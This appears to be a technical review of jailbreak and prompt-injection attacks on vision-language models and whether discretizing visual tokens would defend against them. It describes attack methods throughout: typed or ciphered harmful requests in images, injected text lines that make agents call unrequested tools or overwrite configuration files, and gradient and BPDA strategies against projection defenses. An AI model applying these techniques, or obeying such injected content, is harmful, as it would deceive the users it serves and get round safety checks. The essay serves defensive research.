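By autumn 2026 the strongest models seemed to have improved a lot. Some fell for fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public red-teaming contest. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) then tested whether models could also resist a better attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make an agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The calls were mostly harmless in themselves, so a model couldn't pass just by recognizing danger. The attacker consisted of sixteen agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario. The table gives the percentage of scenarios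 in which the target resisted every attempt.

| Target | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Stronger attacker, all tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

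Gemini 4 Argon appears perfectly robust in the first column, but attacks break it in a third of the scenarios in the last. Q-MLLM's 100% against ImgJP could hide a similar weakness, since it also comes from one attack at limited strength. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models, so the Gemini figures are for the models alone. In a separate test with the filters on, a weaker version of the attack broke 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries.

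Resistance ranged from 1% to 66% across models, even though every target received discrete text. The difference must come from training and capability.

### Whether text attacks still cost more and are easier to filter

One can still argue that discreteness helps, because text attacks take more computation and leave traces that a filter can find. There was good evidence for this in 2023. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. A universal suffix took 513,000 model evaluations, whereas a single gradient can be enough to fool an image classifier.

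That comparison exaggerates the difference for jailbreaks, because making a jailbreak image takes hundreds or thousands of steps. The text attacks needed only about 12 times as much computation as the image attacks on MiniGPT-4, and about 3 times as much on Chameleon.

GCG's suffixes were also easy to spot, and a perplexity filter let through at most 1% of them. When Jain and colleagues optimized the suffixes for low perplexity as well, they found it hard to produce ones that both had low perplexity and jailbroke the model. However, the stricter version of the filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. The researchers left open whether better text optimizers would make language models as easy to attack as image classifiers.

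Better optimizers have since appeared. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write new attack algorithms, starting from more than 30 published ones. With the same computing budget, the best new algorithm got 80% of 40 dangerous requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for other systems, while the best existing algorithm got 48% past it. Another algorithm, that the agents developed on smaller, unrelated models, succeeded on all 50 test cases against a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82%. However, all these attacks need the target's weights, and most of the new algorithms recombine old ideas.

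More importantly, text attackers no longer depend on gradients. The attacks in the two tables above are mostly fluent prose written by language models or people, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful texts didn't look harmful, and that detectors could not catch them without raising many more false alarms. The attacks are also inexpensive when a few hundred queries are enough.

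The reply therefore holds for gradient search over tokens, which Nasr and colleagues still considered unreliable in late 2025, but not for text attacks in general. Claim A, that continuity lets the search run with little compute, likewise holds only for gradient search. Attackers can still use other methods when the input is discrete.

### Harmful requests spelled out in pictures

Images can also jailbreak a model through what they show. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) puts the harmful request into the picture as typed words and keeps the accompanying text prompt harmless. The attacker needs no gradients and no access to the model's weights. The attack succeeded on an average of 82.5% of requests across six open models. Adding random noise to the picture did not stop it, probably because letters stay readable under noise that would ruin a finely tuned pixel pattern.

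Gong and colleagues attribute the jailbreak to safety training that covers text but not visual embeddings. They also mention the "non-discrete nature of visual information", but this explains little, because a tokenizer that preserves enough detail for a model to read a document will also preserve a request typed in an image. Q-MLLM has discrete visual tokens and still answered a few FigStep requests that it had refused as plain text.

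*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) re-tested FigStep on six newer models, with up to five attempts per request. FigStep succeeded on 49.1% of requests to Qwen3-VL-235B and 45.9% to Claude Haiku 4.5, but on only 3.8% to GPT-5.2 and between 10% and 12% to the other three models, which included the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B. Both Qwen models use continuous visual tokens, so continuity can't explain why FigStep succeeded more than four times as often on the larger one.

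### Visual ciphers and their text equivalents

Azulay and colleagues also designed four attacks that hide the request instead of displaying it:

- A visual cipher shows the request as a row of symbols, with a key that gives a word for each symbol.
- Object replacement puts a harmless object where a dangerous one would be, in a scene that still suggests the original.
- Text replacement does the same with a word inside a picture, for example on a book cover.
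- A visual riddle is a picture analogy whose answer is the concept missing from the written prompt.

They built text-only equivalents of the image attacks, such as a cipher of nonsense words with a written key. Object replacement and text replacement share one text equivalent. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. The table gives success rates in percent. A request counts as answered if any of several attempts worked.

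| Model | Cipher: text | Cipher: image | Replacement: text | Object replaced in image | Word replaced in image | Riddle: text | Riddle: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 48.6 | not reported | 6.3 |
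| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |

The most striking result came from the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded 40.9% of the time with images and 10.7% with text. With a single attempt the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%, so the ratio doesn't depend on repeated tries. The paper presents this as an example of a general gap between image and text safety, but the gap isn't uniform in its table. The image version succeeded more often in only 11 of the 23 comparisons, and text riddles beat visual riddles on every model with results for both.

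Differences between models are much larger than most differences between images and text. Gemini 3 Flash answered nearly all the cipher requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 15%, whether the requests came as images or text.

Nobody used gradients to make these pictures, so claim A can't explain the gap on Claude Haiku 4.5. Claim B, that refusals learned on text work less well on visual tokens, fits the gap better. But safety training may not cover visual tokens for reasons unrelated to their continuous form. The training may have included written ciphers and few or no drawn ones. The model may also decode the symbols without recognizing the result as a request it should refuse. Rounding the visual tokens would fix neither problem as long as the symbols stayed legible.

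Preliminary analysis of a smaller Qwen model's internals supports the second possibility. When a harmless object replaced a dangerous one, words for the dangerous object remained prominent in the model's intermediate layers, while activity associated with refusal fell. The model seems to have inferred the hidden meaning without that triggering a refusal.

A model has to understand a picture before it can act on it, so poor recognition can also limit an attack. Azulay and colleagues attribute the weak results of visual riddles to ambiguity, and in many failed attacks the model misunderstood the image rather than refusing. Such attacks may therefore get stronger as models get better at interpreting images.

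A small classifier that reads only the model's answers caught most of the harmful replies to visual ciphers and rarely flagged refusals. Such a filter can be used regardless of how the request arrived, but nobody tried to evade it in this test.

### Repeat-After-Me

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses readable text in images for prompt injection. The user asks an ordinary question about a document, and the attacker controls only the document's image. At the top of the image, the attacker writes out the desired output instead of trying to persuade the model to do a different task. A second language model rewrites this line based on the target's answers, with up to 1,600 queries per case.

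The attacks aimed to make each model reveal private information from its instructions and to make it call a tool with exactly the details the attacker chose, with 100 test cases for each goal. The last column gives the best result on the tool-call goal among images made by gradient methods on other models. Figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | Private information | Tool call | Tool call, gradient-made images |
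|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 47 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 85 | 10 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100 | 96 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 100 | 0 |

On a sixth model, InternVL3.5-38B, the results were 82% and 85% for the two goals. The gradient-made images are a poor guide to what a white-box attacker could do, because they had to transfer from other models and produce an exact output. For an attacker without the weights, though, searching over sentences worked far better than searching over pixels. Repeat-After-Me is in effect a text attack delivered as a picture, and it gains nothing from pixel values being continuous.

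The attack depends on the model reading the line. When Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast until the line nearly matched the page, success on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fell from 47% to 0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still complied in 77% of cases.

They also compared text with images on a simulation of OpenClaw, an assistant agent, connected to a public chat channel. The attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files. Optimized text alone succeeded in 0% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text combined with an optimized image succeeded in 90% and 100%, respectively.

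This gap is large even though the attack used no gradient search, but it may be specific to OpenClaw, which wraps messages from strangers in warnings that may protect the text channel better than the image channel. The test also had no image-only condition. Chen and colleagues placed the images in the user's message, and they expect the attack to work less well when an image arrives as a tool's output, because models are trained to give tool outputs less authority. If so, the source a model attributes an input to matters more than the input's form.

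### Simple defenses against text in images

Chen and colleagues then applied several simple defenses to the tool-call images. The table gives the attack success rates that remained, in percent.

| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Instruction to ignore tool calls the user didn't request | 46 | 8 | 18 |
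| JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution and restoring it | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Separate extraction of the text, with injections removed | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Separate extraction of all text, marked as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

JPEG compression, a form of rounding, cut the attack's success by about half on two models and by a quarter on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It probably made the line of text harder to read, and it would do the same to small print in a genuine document. Marking the extracted text as untrusted reduced the attack's success most consistently, and it works by telling the model where the words came from.

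All of these results are static, because the attacker had optimized the images against undefended models. Adapting an attack to its target can make it much more successful. In the same experiments, a ready-made collection of attack sentences succeeded in 6% of tool-call cases on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and adapting the sentences to each model raised this to 47%.

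## Replacing visual tokens with the nearest words: what was measured and what to expect

Text-space projection gives the language model only vectors that also occur in text, and most of the model's safety training was on text. The evidence so far is one small experiment on fixed inputs and some related work that had other aims. No one seems to have attacked a projected model directly, so we have to infer what an adaptive attacker would achieve from how the method works and from attacks on similar systems.

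### The nearest-word experiment

Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, presented at ICLR 2025, argue that images get past safety training mainly because visual tokens are continuous and behave as outliers among the word embeddings. To test this, they added one step between the connector and the language model of four existing vision-language models. For each visual token h, the step computes its cosine similarity to every word embedding e_i in the vocabulary,

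cos(h, e_i) = (h · e_i) / (‖h‖ ‖e_i‖)

and passes on the word embedding with the highest value. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so a visual token ten times as long as a word embedding can still match it perfectly.

They ran the models on the 265 harmful items in the test set of SPA-VL, a collection of image-question pairs, and on 100 random items from VLSafe, a similar collection. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe, and the figures are the percentages it judged unsafe.

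| Model | SPA-VL, original | SPA-VL, nearest words | VLSafe, original | VLSafe, nearest words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04 | 39.25 | 78 | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75 | 24.91 | 61 | 41 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79 | 35.09 | 77 | 47 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55 | 21.51 | 15 | 7 |

The rate of unsafe answers fell in all eight comparisons, so the effect is probably real, although some of the drops are small. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the number of unsafe answers fell from 122 to 104 on SPA-VL, but the rate almost halved on VLSafe.

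Three of the four models still answered at least 40% of the VLSafe items unsafely. Every visual token they received was an ordinary word embedding, so continuity can't be the reason for those answers.

The test was also static, in that nobody optimized an image against the models, with or without the nearest-word step. Ding and colleagues tested other defenses on an adversarial image made by Qi and colleagues, but they report results for the nearest-word step only on SPA-VL and VLSafe.

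ETA calls the result direct evidence for its hypothesis, but its final defense doesn't replace visual tokens with the nearest words. The defense measures how closely the image matches a list of unsafe topics and scores the model's first answer with a separate reward model. If both checks indicate a problem, it makes the model restart its answer with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant," then picks the best of five candidates for each sentence. The visual tokens stay continuous, yet ETA reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on SPA-VL to 16.98%, less than half the rate with nearest words.

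### How much of the image survives

A model can give fewer unsafe answers because it recognizes harmful content better or because that content no longer reaches it. If a picture shows a weapon and the user asks how to make "this", replacing all 576 visual tokens with the word "the" would also prevent a useful answer. In examples from Ding and colleagues, offensive images turned into related harmful words, so some content survives. Other researchers have since used the same cosine lookup to study what visual tokens contain, and measured how much survives.

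In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked at visual tokens inside the outline of a labeled object, such as a dog. Only about 2% of them had the object's label among their closest words when they entered the language model. This criterion is strict, since "puppy" would not count for a dog, but the result suggests that the nearest words often fail to name what is in the picture.

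Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, used a looser criterion. They gave GPT-5 the five nearest words for a visual token and asked whether any of them related to the image. Across 15 models and all the layers they studied, an average of 32% of visual tokens had at least one related word. The share was between 34% and 62% for models built on the language model OLMo and below 20% for those built on Qwen2. ETA's step keeps only one word, so it would do no better by this criterion.

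The visual tokens contain most of the information, but single words are a poor match for it. Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with the vectors that words acquire after the language model has processed them in a sentence, and found that 68% of the visual tokens became interpretable. Visual tokens that had just entered the model were often most similar to text vectors from layers 8 to 16, so the connector's output seems closer to a partly processed meaning than to a word's initial vector. Fan and colleagues likewise found that a single visual token can carry an object's identity, its color and the number of objects together, which one vocabulary word can rarely do.

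However, replacing some visual tokens with arbitrary words might do little harm. About 40% of visual tokens in the models Fan and colleagues studied were nearly the same for every image, and removing the largest group of these raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score from 52.7 to 53.7.

They also found that visual tokens are much longer vectors than word embeddings. When they shrank the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length without changing their direction, the model understood images less well. The nearest-word step also shortens the vectors, because it replaces each visual token with a word embedding and doesn't rescale it. Part of the drop in unsafe answers could therefore come from weakening the image's influence on the model, regardless of which words the step selects.

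Four controls would separate these explanations:

- A blank image, without the nearest-word step, would show how many unsafe answers depend on the content of the picture.
- Random words in place of the nearest ones would show whether it matters that the words relate to the image. If random words lowered the unsafe rate just as much, the experiment would say nothing about recognizing harmful content.
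- Word embeddings stretched to the length of the tokens they replace would separate the effect of direction from that of length.
- Scores on ordinary image questions would show how much useful content the step destroys. Ding and colleagues report such scores for ETA but not for the nearest-word step.

### Mixing words instead of choosing one

A designer can keep more of the image by replacing each visual token with a weighted mix of word embeddings. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, built a connector of this kind to help models read documents. For a patch vector f from the vision encoder, it computes

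p = softmax(LayerNorm(W₂ · LayerNorm(W₁ · f)))

visual token = Σ_i p_i e_i

The matrix W₁ maps the patch vector into the language model's space, and W₂ turns the result into one score for each word in the vocabulary. LayerNorm rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. The softmax then converts the scores into positive weights p_i that sum to 1, and the connector uses them to average the word embeddings e_i. Such an average is called a convex combination. The possible averages fill the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the triangle between them for three words and its many-sided equivalent for a whole vocabulary.

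The method worked well for its intended purpose. It averaged 58.81 on nine document benchmarks, compared with 53.06 for an ordinary LLaVA-style connector with the same 3-billion-parameter language model and training data.

The word-mixing connector also withstood noise better than the ordinary one. When Masry and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every number in the encoder's output, the ordinary connector's average score fell by 25.54 points, to 27.52, while the word-mixing connector's fell by 1.67 points, to 57.14. A reader might take this difference as a sign of adversarial robustness.

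Random noise is a weaker test than an attack, though. Suppose a patch vector has 1,024 numbers and changing it in one particular direction would do the most damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 in each number has a total length of about 3 · √1,024 = 96, but it spreads that length over all 1,024 directions, so it typically moves the vector by only about 3 in the damaging one. An attacker who could put the same length into that one direction would move the vector 32 times as far along it. Attackers can change patch vectors only by changing pixels, so they can't choose the vectors freely, but they can still target directions that have an effect.

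Some of the resistance to noise may also come from normalization rather than from the use of words. The word-mixing connector normalizes its values twice, which limits how much noise can inflate them. The formula given for the ordinary connector has no such step. Adding the same normalization to the ordinary connector would be a simple way to test this.

The mix is also still continuous. Its weights vary smoothly with the pixels, so standard projected gradient descent can run on the model without modification. The convex hull also contains unfamiliar inputs. For example, the midpoint between two word embeddings lies inside it, but no typed text contains that vector, so text-based safety training never covered it.

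Masry and colleagues averaged the word weights over all patches in 100 document images and found that no word's average exceeded 0.0118. They conclude that a patch can't be reduced to one or a few words. The averages alone don't establish this, because they would also be spread over many words if each patch used a single word but different patches used different ones. The conclusion is still consistent with the other evidence that single words match visual tokens poorly.

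### Captions

Captioning goes further than either kind of projection because it replaces the image with ordinary sentences. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) introduced ECSO, a defense in which the model first answers with the image and then judges whether its answer is safe. If not, it captions the image and answers again with the caption in place of the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper reports safety improvements of 37.6% on MM-SafetyBench images that include typed text and 71.3% on VLSafe.

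Ding and colleagues tested ECSO on the same SPA-VL items as the nearest-word step, so the two can be compared roughly. The figures are percentages of unsafe answers.

| Model | Original | Nearest words | ECSO | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04 | 39.25 | 23.40 | 16.98 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75 | 24.91 | 15.47 | 15.09 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79 | 35.09 | 28.68 | 16.98 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55 | 21.51 | 19.62 | 13.96 |

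Captions did better than nearest words on every model, although both replace the image with items from the same vocabulary. Readable sentences may help the model recognize a harmful request that it would miss in a loose list of words. But ECSO, the captioning method, also checks the model's first answer, which may account for some of its advantage. ETA did best while keeping the visual tokens continuous, so the ranking doesn't follow how discrete the input is.

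ECSO almost completely failed in another test. Ding and colleagues combined Qi and colleagues' adversarial image with a typed instruction to begin the answer with an agreeing phrase. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 97.5% of these requests without a defense and 95.0% with ECSO. The typed instruction, which captioning the image can't remove, is probably responsible, so this result isn't good evidence that the adversarial image survives captioning. On AdvBench, with no image, the same instruction raised the model's unsafe rate from 10.77% to 98.85%, and ECSO lowered that only to 90.19%.

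An adaptive attacker would have other ways around ECSO. The model sees the original image when it judges its first answer and when it writes the caption, so an optimized image could interfere with both steps. Bhagwatkar and colleagues forced captions on UniTok-MLLM, which shows that an attacker can sometimes dictate what a captioner writes. A separate captioning model would make this harder, but the attacker could target that model too.

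### How an attack on the nearest-word step would work

Nearest-word projection doesn't change the pixels, encoder or connector, so an attacker can still move the visual tokens smoothly. Only the projection itself, the last step before the language model, is piecewise constant. A small example with three word embeddings in two dimensions shows what an attacker can do with this.

Suppose an ordinary photograph gives the visual token (3, 1), and the attacker can increase the second coordinate by changing pixels. The table gives the token's cosine similarity to each word at three positions. The last row is the weight of "sure" in a softmax of the similarities with temperature 0.1.

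| Word | Embedding | Token at (3, 1) | Token at (3, 1.2) | Token at (3, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| "sure" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| "never" | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.32 | −0.26 | −0.15 |
| Nearest word | | "lamp" | "lamp" | "sure" |
| Softmax weight of "sure" | | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

When the token moves from (3, 1) to (3, 1.2), the language model still receives "lamp", so the true gradient is zero. Thermometer encoding created the same obstacle. An attacker can get around it in two ways.

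One attack is BPDA, which uses the softmax mix in the backward pass. The weight of "sure" rises from 0.22 to 0.32 before the word changes, so if "sure" gives a lower language model loss than "lamp", the approximate gradient keeps pushing the token upwards. The tokenizer shortcut for Chameleon relied on a similar softmax. AlignVLM's formula shows that a model can even be trained with such a mix.

The other way avoids the nearest-word step altogether. The attacker first chooses a word t_i for each position i and then solves

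maximize Σ_i cos(h_i(x + δ), e_{t_i}), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Here h_i is the visual token before projection. Feature-level attacks on discrete tokenizers use the same approach, but it suits nearest-word projection particularly well because it directly increases the quantity that determines which word the defense selects.

The example also shows how projection can resist an attack. The token has to move only about 0.45 in the best direction to reach "sure", but at least 3 to reach "never". If the encoder lets the attacker move the token by up to 1, the attacker can reach "sure" but not "never". Robustness depends on which words an attacker can reach at each of the 576 positions, and whether some combination of them gets a harmful request answered.

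There is good evidence that attackers can move visual tokens towards chosen words. In *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) wanted to make models waste computation by writing very long answers. They first searched for a short text that had this effect when its embeddings replaced the image, and repeated it to fill all the visual positions. Then they changed each color value in ordinary photographs by at most 8 to maximize the average cosine similarity between the visual tokens and the embeddings of that text. They also penalized uneven similarity, so that no position lagged far behind. This second stage used only the encoder, the connector and the target embeddings.

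On LLaVA-1.5, all 100 altered photographs made the model write until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. The model wrote an average of 108 tokens for the original photographs and 109 for the same photographs with random noise. Luo and colleagues didn't report how often the chosen word became the nearest one, so their attack might lose its effect after projection. But it optimizes almost exactly what an attacker would need to optimize to defeat projection, within a common budget.

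Other work has tried to make images match chosen text without keeping them natural-looking. *Con Instruction* (2025) starts from a noise image and moves the image's visual tokens towards the embeddings of a harmful instruction. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes synthesizing images to match a model's internal representation of a word such as "Jupiter". Someone jailbreaking a chatbot can submit an image that looks unnatural.

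The nearest words also seem unstable under much milder changes. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated visual tokens into their best-matching words and found that the words changed significantly with ordinary variations in a picture, such as an object's size or surroundings. They scored words by dot product instead of cosine similarity, and these variations can alter many pixels a lot, so the result doesn't measure how much an attacker limited to 8/255 could change the words. But it suggests that many visual tokens have no clearly closest word.

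### A jailbreak that survived conversion to words

An attacker could reach new words and still fail if those words had no harmful effect. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*, provide the most relevant evidence on this point, although they were looking for a faster way to attack text-only models and not testing a defense. Their method has four steps:

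1. Connect a vision encoder to the target language model. For Llama 2, this gives a version of MiniGPT-4.
2. Optimize an image so that the combined model starts to comply with 15 harmful requests of one type.
3. Take the visual tokens of that image and find the several nearest words for each one.
4. Sample sequences from these words and add them as a suffix to harmful requests to the original language model, with no image.

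The third step is nearly the same as nearest-word projection. The resulting text still jailbroke Llama 2 on an average of 85.0% of new requests across nine types of harm, compared with 80.1% for the images, so discretization did not remove what made the images work. Success ranged from 44.4% for suicide and self-harm to 100% for drug crimes. The text also worked on other models, succeeding on 42% to 73% of requests to GPT-3.5, depending on the type of harm.

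The conversion worked less well for vectors that didn't come from an image. When Niu and colleagues optimized embeddings freely and then looked up the nearest words, the average success rate was about 33%. A related method, PEZ, which rounds to words during optimization, failed completely. Niu and colleagues think the vision encoder keeps the vectors close to real words because its training matched images with text. This is plausible, but their supporting similarity measurements can't be right as described, since they report an average cosine similarity of 5.02 and a cosine can't exceed 1.

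The 85% probably overstates what one projected image would achieve. Niu and colleagues sampled several suffixes from each image and describe combining them as a way to raise success, whereas ETA's step gives one sequence. They also placed the words after the request, not where the image would be. And they don't report results for suffixes made from the words nearest to an unoptimized image, so it isn't clear how much of the 85% came from optimizing the image and how much from making several attempts. The speed advantage they report is less affected by these problems. Finding text for one type of harm took 0.37 hours through the image and 11.2 hours with GCG.

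Even with these reservations, the result counts against projection. Niu and colleagues optimized the image without accounting for the rounding, and the words still often worked. An attacker who ran the nearest-word step during the search could discard images whose words had no effect and keep improving the others.

ETA's result and this one can both be right, because the words nearest to an ordinary harmful picture may help a model recognize the harm, while those nearest to an optimized picture may work like an adversarial suffix.

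### What projection could still gain

Nearest-word projection does offer one real guarantee. If the step passes on stored word embeddings unchanged, every image becomes a sequence of words that someone could in principle have typed. The set of inputs that images can produce is then a subset of the set that text can produce:

{projected images} ⊂ {sequences of 576 words}

If each of an image's 576 visual tokens is replaced with the nearest word, an image attacker can be no stronger than a text attacker who controls the same positions. If the language model would refuse a request alongside every possible sequence of 576 words, no image could get that request answered. AlignVLM's mixes of word embeddings and learned codebooks don't provide this guarantee, because their vectors need not match the embedding of any single word.

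The guarantee is only as strong as the model's resistance to text attacks, and 576 words give an attacker far more room than the 20 tokens of a GCG suffix. The models in Ding and colleagues' experiment resisted such attacks poorly. The typed instruction to begin with an agreeing phrase raised the unsafe rate on AdvBench from 1.92% to 96.92% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 0% to 37.31% for InternLM-XComposer-2.5. A user doesn't need an image to get harmful answers from such a model. Projection would be more useful against prompt injection, where the attacker may control a picture but not the user's text, and in models that resist text attacks well.

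Projecting visual tokens onto the nearest words could also help text-based refusals work on images. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) compared jailbreaks that succeeded on Qwen2-VL with ones the model refused, using FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The visual tokens in the successful jailbreaks were less similar to a set of unsafe text concepts. The model might refuse more often if projection turned those tokens into plainly harmful words, but projection can only choose words that are already close to the token. A token far from every unsafe concept will probably become a harmless word, so projection may help least with the images that now get past the model's refusals.

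Projection might also make text filtering possible, because a projected image is a list of words that a classifier can take as input. But Fan, Wang and colleagues found that even the words recovered from ordinary images don't form coherent language, so a perplexity filter, which rejects incoherent text, would reject ordinary photographs. A designer would have to train the filter on projected images, and the attacker could then include that filter in the optimization.

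The most dependable benefit is probably that the attacker's search becomes harder. On Chameleon, the real tokenizer reduced the success of one attack by about a third. A similar reduction is a reasonable first guess for projection, but only a guess, because word embeddings are spaced differently from image codes and nobody has measured how many word embeddings an attacker can reach.

Retraining could restore some of the image content that projection destroys, as it does for models with learned codebooks, but it might also weaken the safety benefit. The model could learn to use words as arbitrary codes for visual features, much as AlignVLM learned to represent white space in documents mainly with punctuation marks. The word "knife" at an image position might then no longer mean a knife, and refusals learned from sentences about knives might not apply.

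The evidence suggests that nearest-word projection would lower unsafe rates on fixed test sets, partly by discarding content. Published gradient attacks would likely fail almost completely if run unchanged, so the first results would look excellent. An attack designed for the projection would then likely recover much of the lost success, with more effort. A softmax mix would probably not stop even the unmodified attacks. Any robustness that remained at a small budget would probably depend mostly on how far the encoder lets an attacker move the visual tokens, which adversarial training of the encoder can limit without projection.

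### A test that could prove the prediction wrong

The test needs a vision-language model that refuses nearly all harmful requests typed without an image but often complies when an optimized image is present. Otherwise, projection would have nothing to fix. Researchers would train one version with nearest-word projection and one without, using the same encoder, language model and data, and give attackers the weights of both. With 500 harmful requests, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 2.2 percentage points.

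Each version should face several attacks with equal computing time:

- The standard image attack, unmodified. Against projection it should do almost nothing, and it serves only to show how misleading the usual test would be.
- Images optimized on the version without projection and then shown to the projected one.
- An end-to-end attack with the real nearest-word step in the forward pass and a softmax mix in the backward pass, repeated with several temperatures and random starting points.
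- A two-stage attack that finds a text jailbreak made of reachable words and then moves the visual tokens towards those words.
- A search that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, in case the approximate gradients are misleading.
- Readable text in the picture, which needs no optimization.

Testing the optimized images at perturbation limits of 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 would show whether attacks succeed more often when the attacker can change the image more. A run with no limit matters most for jailbreaks by users, who can submit any image. The researchers should count both harmful answers and how often a visual token is replaced with the word the attacker chose. Without the second count, a failed attack could mean either that the attacker couldn't produce the chosen words or that the words had no effect.

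Several controls would make the result interpretable:

| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests with no image, a blank image and an ordinary photograph | How many harmful answers occur without an attack |
| Random words at the image positions | Whether projection works only by removing content |
| A text attack that can choose all 576 words freely | Whether jailbreaks exist among the sequences that projection allows |
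| Scores on object recognition, image questions and reading | How much of the image the model can still use |
| Both versions again, with an adversarially trained encoder | Whether projection adds anything once the encoder is stable |

The evidence would support projection as a defense if the best attack on the projected version, including the unlimited one, did no better than an ordinary photograph, while the same effort jailbroke the unprojected version on most requests. The free text attack would also have to succeed, to show that harmful word sequences exist and images can't reach them, rather than only that the language model refuses everything. Finally, the projected version would need to stay within a few points of the unprojected one on ordinary image tasks.

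The prediction here would be right if the end-to-end or two-stage attack succeeded nearly as often against the projected version as against the continuous one. If random words protected the model as well as the nearest words did on the fixed harmful inputs, that would count against projection for a different reason, because the safety gain would then come from keeping the model from seeing the image. If the best attack succeeded on, say, 50% of harmful requests to the projected version and 75% to the continuous one, projection would be a useful obstacle, but the model would still answer half of the harmful requests.
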